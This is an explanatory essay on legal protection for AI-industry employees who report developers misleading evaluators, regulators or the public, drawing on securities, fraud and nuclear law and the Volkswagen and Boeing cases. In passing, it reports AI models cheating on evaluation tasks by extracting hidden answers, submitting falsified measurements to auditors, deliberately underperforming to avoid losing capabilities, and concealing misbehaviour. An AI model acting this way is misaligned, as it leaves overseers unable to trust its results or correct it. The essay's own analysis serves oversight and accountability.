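# Protecting employees who report deception of evaluators, regulators or the public about AI risks

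## What employees report and what legal protection consists of

Whistleblower protection law forbids employers to punish people, usually employees, for reporting misconduct. In the AI industry, the reports at issue concern what developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, have told outsiders about the risks of those models. Outsiders depend heavily on what developers tell them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the staff who carry out a company's safety rules know more than customers or governments, and often more than the company's own board, about whether the company follows them. When a developer misleads someone about risk, an employee may be the only person outside the group responsible who can recognise it. Interest in protecting such employees grew from 2024, and statutes, dismissals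 at OpenAI and a lawsuit followed in 2025 and 2026.

Suppose a developer asks an external evaluator to test whether a new model could carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. Instead of the finished model, a manager sends an earlier version that fails most of the hard tasks, and writes that it is the strongest the company has. The evaluator finds little to worry about, and the company quotes the finding at launch. An engineer who has run both versions then sees the manager's message.

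The case is made up, but evaluators do rely on developers in this way. METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI models, listed the assurances from OpenAI that its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR wrote that it assumed these statements were true and had not verified them. Its own checks gave it no reason to think it was seriously underestimating the model, though it called some of that evidence weak.

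### From the internal test to the public statement

Safety information starts with internal tests, whose results depend on scoring and on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. METR (2026) tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a human would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Some internal tests also concern models that outsiders have not heard of. Developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before release, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien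 and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*; Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

The developer then condenses its tests into a system card, the report it publishes with a model, and detail is lost. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives the example of a report that says a model scores "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. The developer also chooses which tests to include. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of developers, notes that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

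An external evaluator's report ought to correct for this, but evaluators depend on what the developer gives them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe inconsistent access, information that evaluators often cannot verify, and evaluation periods of days rather than weeks. Two evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under such conditions, evaluators can miss a dangerous capability.

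The developer may also have a say over what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reported that the review changed none of its conclusions. The terms were looser for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No company could veto the report, but each could redact its own non-public information or silently drop out partway through. METR also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

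Regulators receive filings that draw on the same material. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must submit a report on risks, mitigations and external evaluations before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In California, large developers send a state agency quarterly summaries of their risk assessments. Any error in the underlying documents carries over into these filings. In the invented case, the developer could copy the evaluator's finding into its filing, and the regulator would have no obvious reason to question it.

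The public usually gets the least detail. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that when METR reviewed part of a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic, it saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. There can be good reasons to redact, such as security, but readers then cannot judge what is missing. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that the public also needs to know how long and how deeply an evaluator could test, who paid, and what the evaluator was free to disclose. Without that information, people may mistake a brief test for an assurance of safety.

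### Three kinds of misconduct

Much of this loss is innocent. Where it is not, the misconduct takes one of three forms, and they call for different evidence.

- Concealed capabilities. The developer knows that a model can do something dangerous and hides this from someone who has a right to know, or whom it has told otherwise. Secrecy alone is not misconduct: developers have trade secrets to guard, and they withhold some details of chemical and biological threats so that criminals cannot use them. Proving concealment takes technical evidence of what the model can do.
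- Misleading statements. The developer gives a false picture of a risk or of its own precautions, for example by announcing that it has followed its safety framework, the published account of how it assesses and manages severe risks. Proof means comparing words with practice, which is difficult when the words are vague. Homewood and colleagues cite OpenAI's first framework, which called its own risk thresholds "speculative".
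- Suppressed evaluation results. Someone runs a test, gets an unwelcome answer and keeps it out of the document where a reader would expect to find it. The test log and the published report, side by side, may be enough to show this.

One episode can include all of them. In the invented case, the manager concealed a capability by making a misleading statement. If the company also left the engineer's results for the finished version out of the system card, it suppressed an evaluation result.

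A developer that deceives others differs from a model that deceives its developer. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that in Apollo Research's tests before release, the model sometimes submitted falsified measurements to auditors or underperformed on purpose to avoid losing capabilities. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had itself shared such incidents. If a model underperforms deliberately and the developer passes on the low score in good faith, the evaluator has a false figure but the company has not lied. The company starts to deceive when its staff discover the underperformance and it lets the figure stand. An employee who reports the model's behaviour is warning of a danger, while one who reports the company's silence is alleging misconduct, and a law may protect only one of these reports.

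### The elements of deception

Lawyers usually break deception into four elements, though particular statutes drop or relax some of them. First, the speaker must have made a false statement or a misleading omission, meaning they left out a fact without which the rest gives a false impression. Second, the statement or omission must be material, meaning important enough to affect the judgement of the person relying on it. Third, the speaker must have known the truth. Fourth, someone must have relied on what the speaker said.

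Reliance is often the easiest to show for AI, since evaluators such as METR list in writing the assurances they depend on. Materiality depends on how close the hidden fact comes to a threshold that matters. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised this to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting the model's cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Neither change affected METR's conclusion, because it expected catastrophic risks of the kinds it was studying only from models with horizons above about 20 hours. Hiding a gap of that size from METR would therefore be immaterial, but hiding a version with a 30-hour horizon would be material.

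It can be hard to prove that a developer's claim about a model is false. "Our strongest model" might mean the strongest one due for release, the strongest on a certain benchmark, or the strongest with its safeguards on. Estimates for a single model have ranged from 11 to 270 hours, so a developer can pick a flattering figure that is not plainly wrong.

That same uncertainty makes knowledge the hardest element to prove in most cases. A developer accused of understating a capability can answer, often plausibly, that it believed the lower figure. Knowledge is also scattered, and the engineer who ran the test may never have met the person who wrote the public statement. Outside checks currently help little. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of audit. At the lowest, where some recent assessments sit, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional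 concealment. At the next level, they would check that the model they test is the one the company deploys, which might expose the swap in the invented case. The paper estimated that the highest level, designed to detect active deception, might be feasible by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. Until then, the best evidence of what a company knew will tend to be internal records like the manager's message, and employees are the people who see them.

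### The parts of an anti-retaliation law

An employee can be protected from retaliation without proving those four elements. Anti-retaliation laws set their own conditions for a protected disclosure, which is a report for which the employer may not dismiss, demote, threaten or otherwise harm the employee. These laws differ in six respects.

Legal protection depends first on who is covered. California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees but not contractors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this a serious gap, because developers often hire contractors to probe models for dangerous behaviour. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) propose covering evaluators' staff too. They also want laws to protect reports that people make as part of their job. Because a safety researcher's job consists largely of raising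 concerns, an employer could otherwise argue that the researcher was not whistleblowing.

The most disputed part of legal protection is what a report must be about to qualify. A violation standard, such as the one in section 1102.5, protects only reports of lawbreaking. A danger standard also protects reports of a specific and substantial danger, even if no one broke a law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, cite examples in the statutes for federal employees and railway workers and in Illinois's general law. The argument for the danger standard is that few laws govern AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* imagines a company that releases a model even though its tests show that the model can, with a little coaxing, give extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon. If no law forbids the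 release, section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who tells the government. Breaking the company's own safety policy may not be illegal either. Bullock and Arnold nevertheless advise against making a breach of company policy the test, because that would reward companies for having weak policies.

In the invented case, the violation standard protects the engineer only if a law forbids misleading a private evaluator, and the danger standard protects her only if the hidden capability is dangerous enough, however blatant the lie. SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, partly solves this problem by prohibiting certain false statements about catastrophic risk.

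The law must also say what the employee has to believe. Most proposals require a reasonable belief, which Ganz and Koch define as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. The engineer has run both versions and read the message, so she would probably qualify, and she would keep her protection even if the earlier version turned out to be the stronger one. Illinois requires only a good-faith belief.

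Protection often depends on who receives the report. Section 1102.5 covers reports to a government agency, to a person with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A private evaluator is none of these, so the engineer would be taking a risk if she told the evaluator that her employer had misled it. Ganz and Koch note that international best practice protects public disclosure in grave or urgent cases. They regard such protection as unprecedented in the United States, so they do not recommend it for American bills.

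The burden of proof decides many cases, because employers seldom admit why they fired someone. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) shows how a two-step burden works. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at UBS, had to certify that his reports were independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew them, and the firm fired him shortly afterwards. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers publicly traded companies, he had to show only that his complaint was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The firm then had to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. The Court held unanimously that an employee does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

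The last element is the remedy, typically reinstatement or money. Remedies are unusually important in this industry because of how employees are paid. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures showing median pay for engineers at Anthropic of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity, a form of pay that existing statutes do not explicitly mention. They also note that a dismissed foreign employee may lose the right to stay in the country and pursue a claim. Fines add little pressure, since California's Labor Commissioner can impose at most $10,000 per violation.

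### Rewards and confidentiality agreements

Most anti-retaliation laws limit what employees lose by reporting but don't reward them for it. The best-known exception is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their tips contributed to, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends rewards and protection as separate measures for AI.

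Protection from dismissal does not automatically release anyone from a confidentiality agreement either. Some courts refuse to enforce such agreements against legitimate whistleblowers, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can use broad agreements to defeat a whistleblower statute unless the statute declares them unenforceable. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer could therefore take the test logs to a lawyer if she suspected that the company had broken a law. The immunity would not apply if she suspected only a danger, and neither it nor section 1102.5 would protect her if she sent the logs to a journalist.

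## Laws against deceiving auditors, inspectors and investors before AI-specific rules

Before California passed SB 53 in 2025, no American statute specifically addressed false statements about catastrophic risks from AI. Congress and federal agencies had written separate rules for lies to accountants, investors and government officials, with different protections for employees who report each kind. These rules still apply to AI developers where their terms cover the conduct.

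Suppose a developer writes, "We believe our model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack on its own," while its test logs show that the finished model did so several times. Whether the developer has broken the law, and whether an engineer can safely report it, depends largely on who received the statement.

### Accountants

Public companies must have an independent accountant check their financial statements. Rule 13b2-2, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1979, bars directors and officers from making "a materially false or misleading statement to an accountant" in connection with an audit. Congress ordered a stronger version in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud. The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) extended the rule to anyone acting under the direction of an officer or director.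 That can include a junior employee, or a customer who sends the auditor a false confirmation at an executive's request.

The SEC's rule applies if a person knew *or should have known* that their conduct, if successful, could make the financial statements materially misleading, even if they did not intend to defraud anyone. An attempt is enough, even if the auditor is not deceived. Some companies and lawyers who commented on the draft wanted the rule to require proof of intent. The SEC refused, partly because the old rule on misleading auditors had never required it. It said it did not intend to punish honest and reasonable mistakes, or people who argue with their auditors.

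The SEC also listed examples of improper pressure on an auditor, such as offering a bribe, supplying a misleading legal analysis or threatening to cancel the engagement if the auditor objects. Commenters suggested adding undue time pressure and late delivery of information, and the SEC agreed that either could count in some circumstances. AI evaluators often work with little time and incomplete information, though that alone would not show that a developer meant to mislead them.

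Rule 13b2-2 would rarely apply to the sentence about cyberattacks, because it covers only audits and reviews of financial statements that a company must file with the SEC. The sentence would have to concern the company's accounts, for instance by hiding a large liability. The rule also does not cover lies to a company's internal auditors. A companion rule forbids falsifying a company's accounting records, but no equivalent rule covers safety test logs.

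### Investors

Under securities fraud law, the SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids untrue statements and misleading omissions of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. The rule applies to private companies as well as public ones, so an AI developer can violate it while raising venture capital. A violation requires intent to deceive or, in most courts, severe recklessness. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of information available. A model's hidden capability might meet that test if it were likely to delay a launch or expose the company to lawsuits, but danger to the public does not by itself make a fact material.

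Developers' safety claims are often opinions, and the Supreme Court set out how to judge those in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued, alleging that it took kickbacks from drug makers. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out wrong. An opinion can still create liability if:

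- the speaker does not actually hold it;
- it contains a false statement of fact, such as a claim about the tests behind it;
- it leaves out facts about how the speaker formed it, and the omission misleads a reasonable investor.

As an example of a misleading omission, the Court described a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The Court also said that investors cannot expect every known fact to support an opinion. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company does not have to mention those doubts. *Omnicare* concerned registration statements, the documents that companies file before selling shares to the public, but appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

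The words "we believe" therefore give the developer some protection. If its executives had read the logs and privately thought the model could carry out an attack, the sentence would be false. If they sincerely attributed the successes to a faulty test, the case would depend on what they left out. Investors would probably assume that the company's own tests did not flatly contradict its belief. An engineer who merely disagreed with her colleagues' reading of the tests would be in much the same position as the junior lawyer. Her case would be stronger if she had logs of repeated successes that nobody had explained.

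Vague praise carries even less legal risk for the speaker, because courts call it "puffery" and hold that reasonable investors do not rely on it. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp.* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a suit over the health insurer's general statements about its commitment to integrity and its compliance policies, even though regulators had found serious compliance failures. Courts would probably treat a developer's statement that "safety is at the heart of our work" the same way. The statement "We give outside evaluators our strongest model before every release" is less likely to count as puffery, because someone can check it.

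Silence is usually lawful under Rule 10b-5. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that a company had not discussed a threat to its business. Its subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, and international rules were about to restrict the use of such fuel in shipping. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a pure omission cannot support a claim under the part of the rule that deals with misleading statements, even if another regulation required disclosure, although a half-truth can. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

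On that reasoning, a developer that publishes nothing about cyberattacks has not broken this part of the rule, but one that announces its model "passed our cyberattack tests" and leaves out the tests it failed may have. Publishing more about safety exposes a developer to more legal claims of this kind, which gives it a reason to disclose less when outsiders want more disclosure.

### Reporting fraud on investors

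Enron's collapse also led to the main protection for employees who report such fraud. The Supreme Court later recounted Congress's finding that a "corporate code of silence" had discouraged Enron's staff from reporting fraud even internally. Outside lawyers had advised the company that the law at the time generally did not forbid retaliation.

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, reproduced in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, covers companies with registered securities and their consolidated subsidiaries. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of any SEC rule, or a breach of federal law on fraud against shareholders. They may report to a federal agency, Congress, or a supervisor or colleague with power to investigate. An employee has 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, and can go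 to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days of the filing. An employment contract cannot waive these rights or send the dispute to private arbitration.

An engineer at Google or Meta could use section 806 if she reasonably believed that the sentence about cyberattacks had deceived shareholders. A complaint that the model was dangerous would not be enough. The statute also does not list external evaluators or journalists among the people she could tell. If she worked for a developer with no registered or publicly reported securities, she would normally have no claim under section 806 unless the developer was acting as a contractor to a public company.

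That exception comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014). Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds were public companies but, like most mutual funds, had no employees. Lawson said she suffered retaliation after questioning accounting methods that she thought overstated the funds' expenses, and Zang said his employer fired him for pointing out inaccuracies in a draft SEC filing. The Court held that section 806 protects the employees of a public company's contractors. Otherwise, the law would have protected no one in a position to see fraud at a mutual fund. The Court also pointed to Enron's accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, whose employees had faced retaliation when they tried to expose misconduct.

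If an AI evaluator hired by a public company fired staff who had reported that the client was defrauding its shareholders, they could argue that *Lawson* protects them as a contractor's employees. They might not succeed. Morgan Lewis' *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies’ Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014) highlights limits that the Court mentioned but did not adopt, including one that would exclude contracts not meant to run for "a significant period of time". That limit might exclude a contract for a test lasting a few days.

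Employees also have to connect the report to the punishment. In *Murray v. UBS*, described in the previous section, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Trevor Murray did not have to prove retaliatory intent, by which it meant something like animus, a wish to harm him for speaking up. He did have to prove that his report was a "contributing factor" in his punishment. In February 2025 the appeals court threw out his jury verdict for a second time and ordered a new trial, this time because the trial judge had defined "contributing factor" too loosely.

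The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers whistleblowers more money and more time to sue, but only if they report to the SEC. Paul Somers, the employee in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), had reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC, and lost his job shortly afterwards. An SEC regulation would have protected him, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that the statute clearly did not, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commission. Somers argued that this made protection depend on whether an employee happened to report to the SEC as well. The Court replied that Congress had wanted to encourage people to tell the SEC, and could sensibly reserve protection for those who did.

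Dodd-Frank gives a winning employee double back pay and normally allows six years to sue, while Sarbanes-Oxley gives single back pay and allows 180 days to file a complaint. The Court added that someone who reports both to a manager and to the SEC can claim Dodd-Frank's protection even if the employer retaliates only for the internal report. An engineer who plans to tell her manager about a fraud on investors therefore has a good reason to file with the SEC first. Dodd-Frank also covers private employers, so it is the more useful statute for employees of a privately held AI developer.

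SEC Rule 21F-17, which the National Law Review quotes, forbids "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Cahill's *SEC and CFTC Step Up Enforcement of Whistleblower Protection in Confidentiality Agreements* (2024) traces enforcement to a 2015 case against KBR, an engineering contractor. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign statements warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC fined KBR although it knew of no employee whom the statement had silenced.

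In 2023 the SEC applied Rule 21F-17 to a private company, Monolith Resources, whose separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. The following year, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements under the same rule. Mondaq's *SEC Continues to Police Confidentiality Provisions for Theoretical Whistleblower Suppression* notes that the rule creates no private right of action. Employees therefore cannot sue under it, and its force depends on whether the SEC chooses to bring cases.

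### Government officials

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code, *Statements or entries generally*, is the general law against lying to the federal government. It makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement, or hide a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device", in a matter within the jurisdiction of any branch of the federal government. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. The law applies even if the speaker was not under oath and the government lost no money.

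If the developer sent the sentence about cyberattacks to federal officials who were testing its model, section 1001 would probably apply, even if the developer had volunteered for the test. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person who wrote the sentence knew it was false, which is much harder than meeting the "should have known" test for misleading accountants. Concealment is even harder to prosecute, because courts generally require a legal duty to disclose the hidden fact. Section 1001 also does not cover a statement made only to a state agency.

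The nuclear industry has a stricter rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Completeness and accuracy of information* requires power companies to give the agency information that is "complete and accurate in all material respects". The regulation dates from 1987 and does not require a breach to be knowing or intentional. It also covers records that the company must keep, whether or not the NRC asks for them. The NRC's newer licensing rules impose the same duty on holders of approved reactor designs, according to the eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information*. If the sentence about cyberattacks left out a material result, the logs would be enough to show a breach of a rule like this, and the developer's sincerity would affect only the penalty.

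A second part of the nuclear rule requires a company to notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with a significant implication for public health and safety. A company breaks this part only if it has itself identified the information as significant, so managers could in theory avoid the duty by never reaching that conclusion. An engineer's written warning makes that harder by giving them something specific to assess and leaving a record of when they received it.

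The nuclear employee statute, described in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, protects workers who tell their employer about an alleged violation of nuclear law, testify about it, or refuse to do something unlawful after pointing out that it is illegal. It applies to power companies, contractors, subcontractors and the NRC. The burden of proof works in the same two steps as in Murray's case. Employees who deliberately cause a violation on their own initiative lose their protection.

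The statute also separates the safety warning from the employee's retaliation complaint, so a mistaken or badly handled complaint should not keep the NRC from acting on a valid warning. The NRC may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because a complaint is pending, or treat a Labor Department finding of no retaliation as evidence that the hazard does not exist.

Nuclear workers can also report directly to the regulator. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-08* (1984) reminded the industry that giving the Commission information about possible violations was a protected activity. The NRC can itself punish retaliation, with sanctions that include fines and the suspension or revocation of a licence (NRC, 2007). A company that needs a licence to operate has much more to fear from losing it than from an award of back pay.

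Few industries have such a complete system. The Supreme Court noted in *Lawson* that the Labor Department administered some 20 whistleblower provisions, and most of them cover a single industry or subject. No general civil statute protects private employees who report a breach of section 1001. Sarbanes-Oxley made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against anyone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. But prosecutors decide whether to use that law, and it does not cover reports to a manager.

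### Two cases of deceived testers

Volkswagen and Boeing both misled the officials who checked their products.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of two Volkswagen diesel cars on the road. One emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Both models had passed the official laboratory tests because their software recognised the test from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position, and only then switched the emissions controls fully on. (Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, but Volkswagen's engineers designed this behaviour deliberately.) For more than a year after the university published its findings in May 2014, the company gave federal and Californian regulators false technical explanations. According to facts Volkswagen later admitted, an employee went against his superiors' instructions in August 2015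 and told California's regulator that the cars treated emissions differently in the laboratory. The company formally admitted the cheating the next month.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements, and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. American courts sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. Schmidt had helped mislead the regulators about the university's findings. In May 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

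Prosecutors could prove intent from the software itself. There is no innocent reason to hide from regulators a program that detects an emissions test and changes the exhaust. The case against Boeing depended much more on what particular people knew.

The Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Evaluation Group decides how much training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft. Boeing wanted the 737 MAX to require little training, which would save airlines money. The plane had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. Boeing had told the group that MCAS worked only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre, but its engineers later extended it to low speeds. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft, noticed this in a simulator in November 2016 and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

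According to the Justice Department, the two men then kept the change from the group, which removed MCAS from its final report. Airline manuals and training also omitted it. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The department agreed to defer prosecution in return for more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, and Boeing admitted the facts. Forkner went to trial on fraud charges. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. In 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing offered to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The department then chose not to prosecute, and the judge dismissed the charge at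 its request in November 2025, although he wrote that he did not think dismissal served the public interest.

Forkner's first statements to the group were false, but by his own account he did not know it. He could be accused of concealment only for his conduct after the simulator session. An AI company could easily be in the same position if one team told an evaluator what a model could do and another team then improved it. Whoever noticed the discrepancy would have important information and would need protection to report it. Boeing's staff had little certainty at the time that aviation law protected them. The whistleblower statute of 2000 named airlines and their contractors, but Congress did not explicitly add aircraft manufacturers until December 2020, after both crashes.

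### Reports of lawbreaking and reports of danger

California's Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees across industries who have reasonable cause to believe that they are disclosing a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local rule. It bars employers from adopting policies that prevent such reports and from punishing employees who refuse to take part in a violation. Employees are protected even if reporting problems is part of their job. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that the law also covers reports of information the recipient already knew.

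An engineer could rely on section 1102.5 if she told a manager that the sentence about cyberattacks had gone to investors or federal officials, because it could then violate securities fraud law or section 1001. If the sentence had appeared only in a private conversation, she would have to identify another law that it broke.

Since 1978, federal employees have been protected when they disclose what they reasonably believe to be "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if they cannot point to a law that was broken. Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. A general fear that AI might one day be dangerous would probably not qualify, but a record of a model completing a specific attack a week before its planned release would have a much better chance.

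Federal whistleblower law sometimes protects government employees who go to the press. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the Transportation Security Administration was cancelling missions on overnight flights despite a warning of hijackings. The agency fired him for revealing sensitive security information. The whistleblower statute withholds protection only if a law itself forbids the disclosure or a president has ordered secrecy. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for MacLean because only the agency's regulations prohibited his disclosure. This standard could protect a government scientist who tests AI models, but not an engineer doing similar work at a private developer, because the statute covers only government employees and applicants.

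### Trade secrets

Companies have a serious objection to broader protection because a test log can reveal how a developer trains its models, what its next product can do and which safeguards fail. An employee might take such records to a competitor and claim to be a whistleblower, or publish details that help attackers. But Katyal (2019) argued in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that secrecy around proprietary algorithms was a central obstacle to holding their makers accountable. Her example was Christopher Wylie, who exposed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles. He risked liability for breaking his confidentiality agreements, and his disclosures set off federal inquiries.

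Congress tried to satisfy both sides in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 by limiting who may receive the secret. The Act's immunity for confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers, described in the previous section, covers criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law. People may also include trade secrets in court papers filed under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in any confidentiality agreement with an employee, contractor or consultant, or they cannot recover extra damages or legal fees if they later sue that person under the Act.

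The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act leaves whistleblowers with considerable risks. It does not excuse breaking into files that the employee had no right to open, and it does not expressly bar a claim for breach of contract. It also may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the employer's trade secret claim at the outset because it did not yet have the facts to decide whether the immunity applied. California's section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. An engineer would be safer describing the problem to an official than handing over logs, though the description would be weaker evidence.

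### Evaluators who work by private agreement

These laws do not cover most external evaluators of AI. An organisation such as METR does not audit financial statements, so Rule 13b2-2 does not protect it from lies. It is not a government body, so lying to it is not by itself a crime under section 1001. Its rights come mainly from its agreement with the developer. If the developer breaks a promise to provide its strongest model, the evaluator may be able to sue, but it may not want to risk losing access to the next model. It would also struggle to show that it had lost money as a result.

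Federal fraud law has a similar limitation. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and the Supreme Court held in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) that depriving someone of valuable economic information is not enough. A developer that tricks an evaluator into an overly favourable finding usually deprives the evaluator only of accurate information. In California, an engineer could try relying on the Civil Code, which makes a person liable for deceiving someone into changing position "to his injury or risk". If a court accepted that as the kind of law section 1102.5 covers, her report to a manager might be protected, but she would be risking her job on an uncertain argument.

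An engineer who runs tests has a stronger legal position once the developer uses the evaluator's finding elsewhere. If the developer quotes the finding to raise money, she can report possible securities fraud to the SEC and claim protection under Dodd-Frank. If it sends the finding to a federal agency, she can report a possible breach of section 1001, and California law would cover her. But she has to know where the finding went, and she may never see the investor presentation or the letter to the agency.

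None of these laws clearly protects an employee who tells the evaluator about the deception, even though the evaluator could correct the finding faster than anyone else. The evaluator's own staff are little better protected if they discover the deception. Under the older law, an evaluator that publishes its suspicions without the developer's consent may face a claim for breach of contract, even if the suspicions are correct. In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal safe harbours for outside evaluators in addition to protection for whistleblowers.

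## How well whistleblower protection worked in other industries

Few employees who complained of retaliation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act have won, even though Congress gave them a favourable burden of proof. Research on corporate fraud is more encouraging, since it finds that employees uncover a good deal of fraud and seem to report more when they have less to lose or more money to gain by doing so. None of the data come from AI developers, so how far the results apply to them depends on the design of each study.

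### What happened to well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they read interviews and press reports and filled in 58 fields, including the person's motives, who received each report and what happened afterwards. Because some facts were missing, they give many results as ranges, counting unknown cases as "no" for the low figure and "yes" for the high one.

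Employers and others retaliated in 57–67% of the cases. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), and at least four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. At least 87% appeared to have a moral motive, though at least a third also held a grudge. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. Only four people (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified.

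The sample leaves out most whistleblowers. Beri and Baker acknowledge that it contains only successful reports and favours famous ones. An engineer who warned her manager, lost her job and signed a settlement would probably not be on either list, nor would a colleague who kept quiet. Without such people, the study cannot show why some employees speak up and others don't, or whether legal protection helps.

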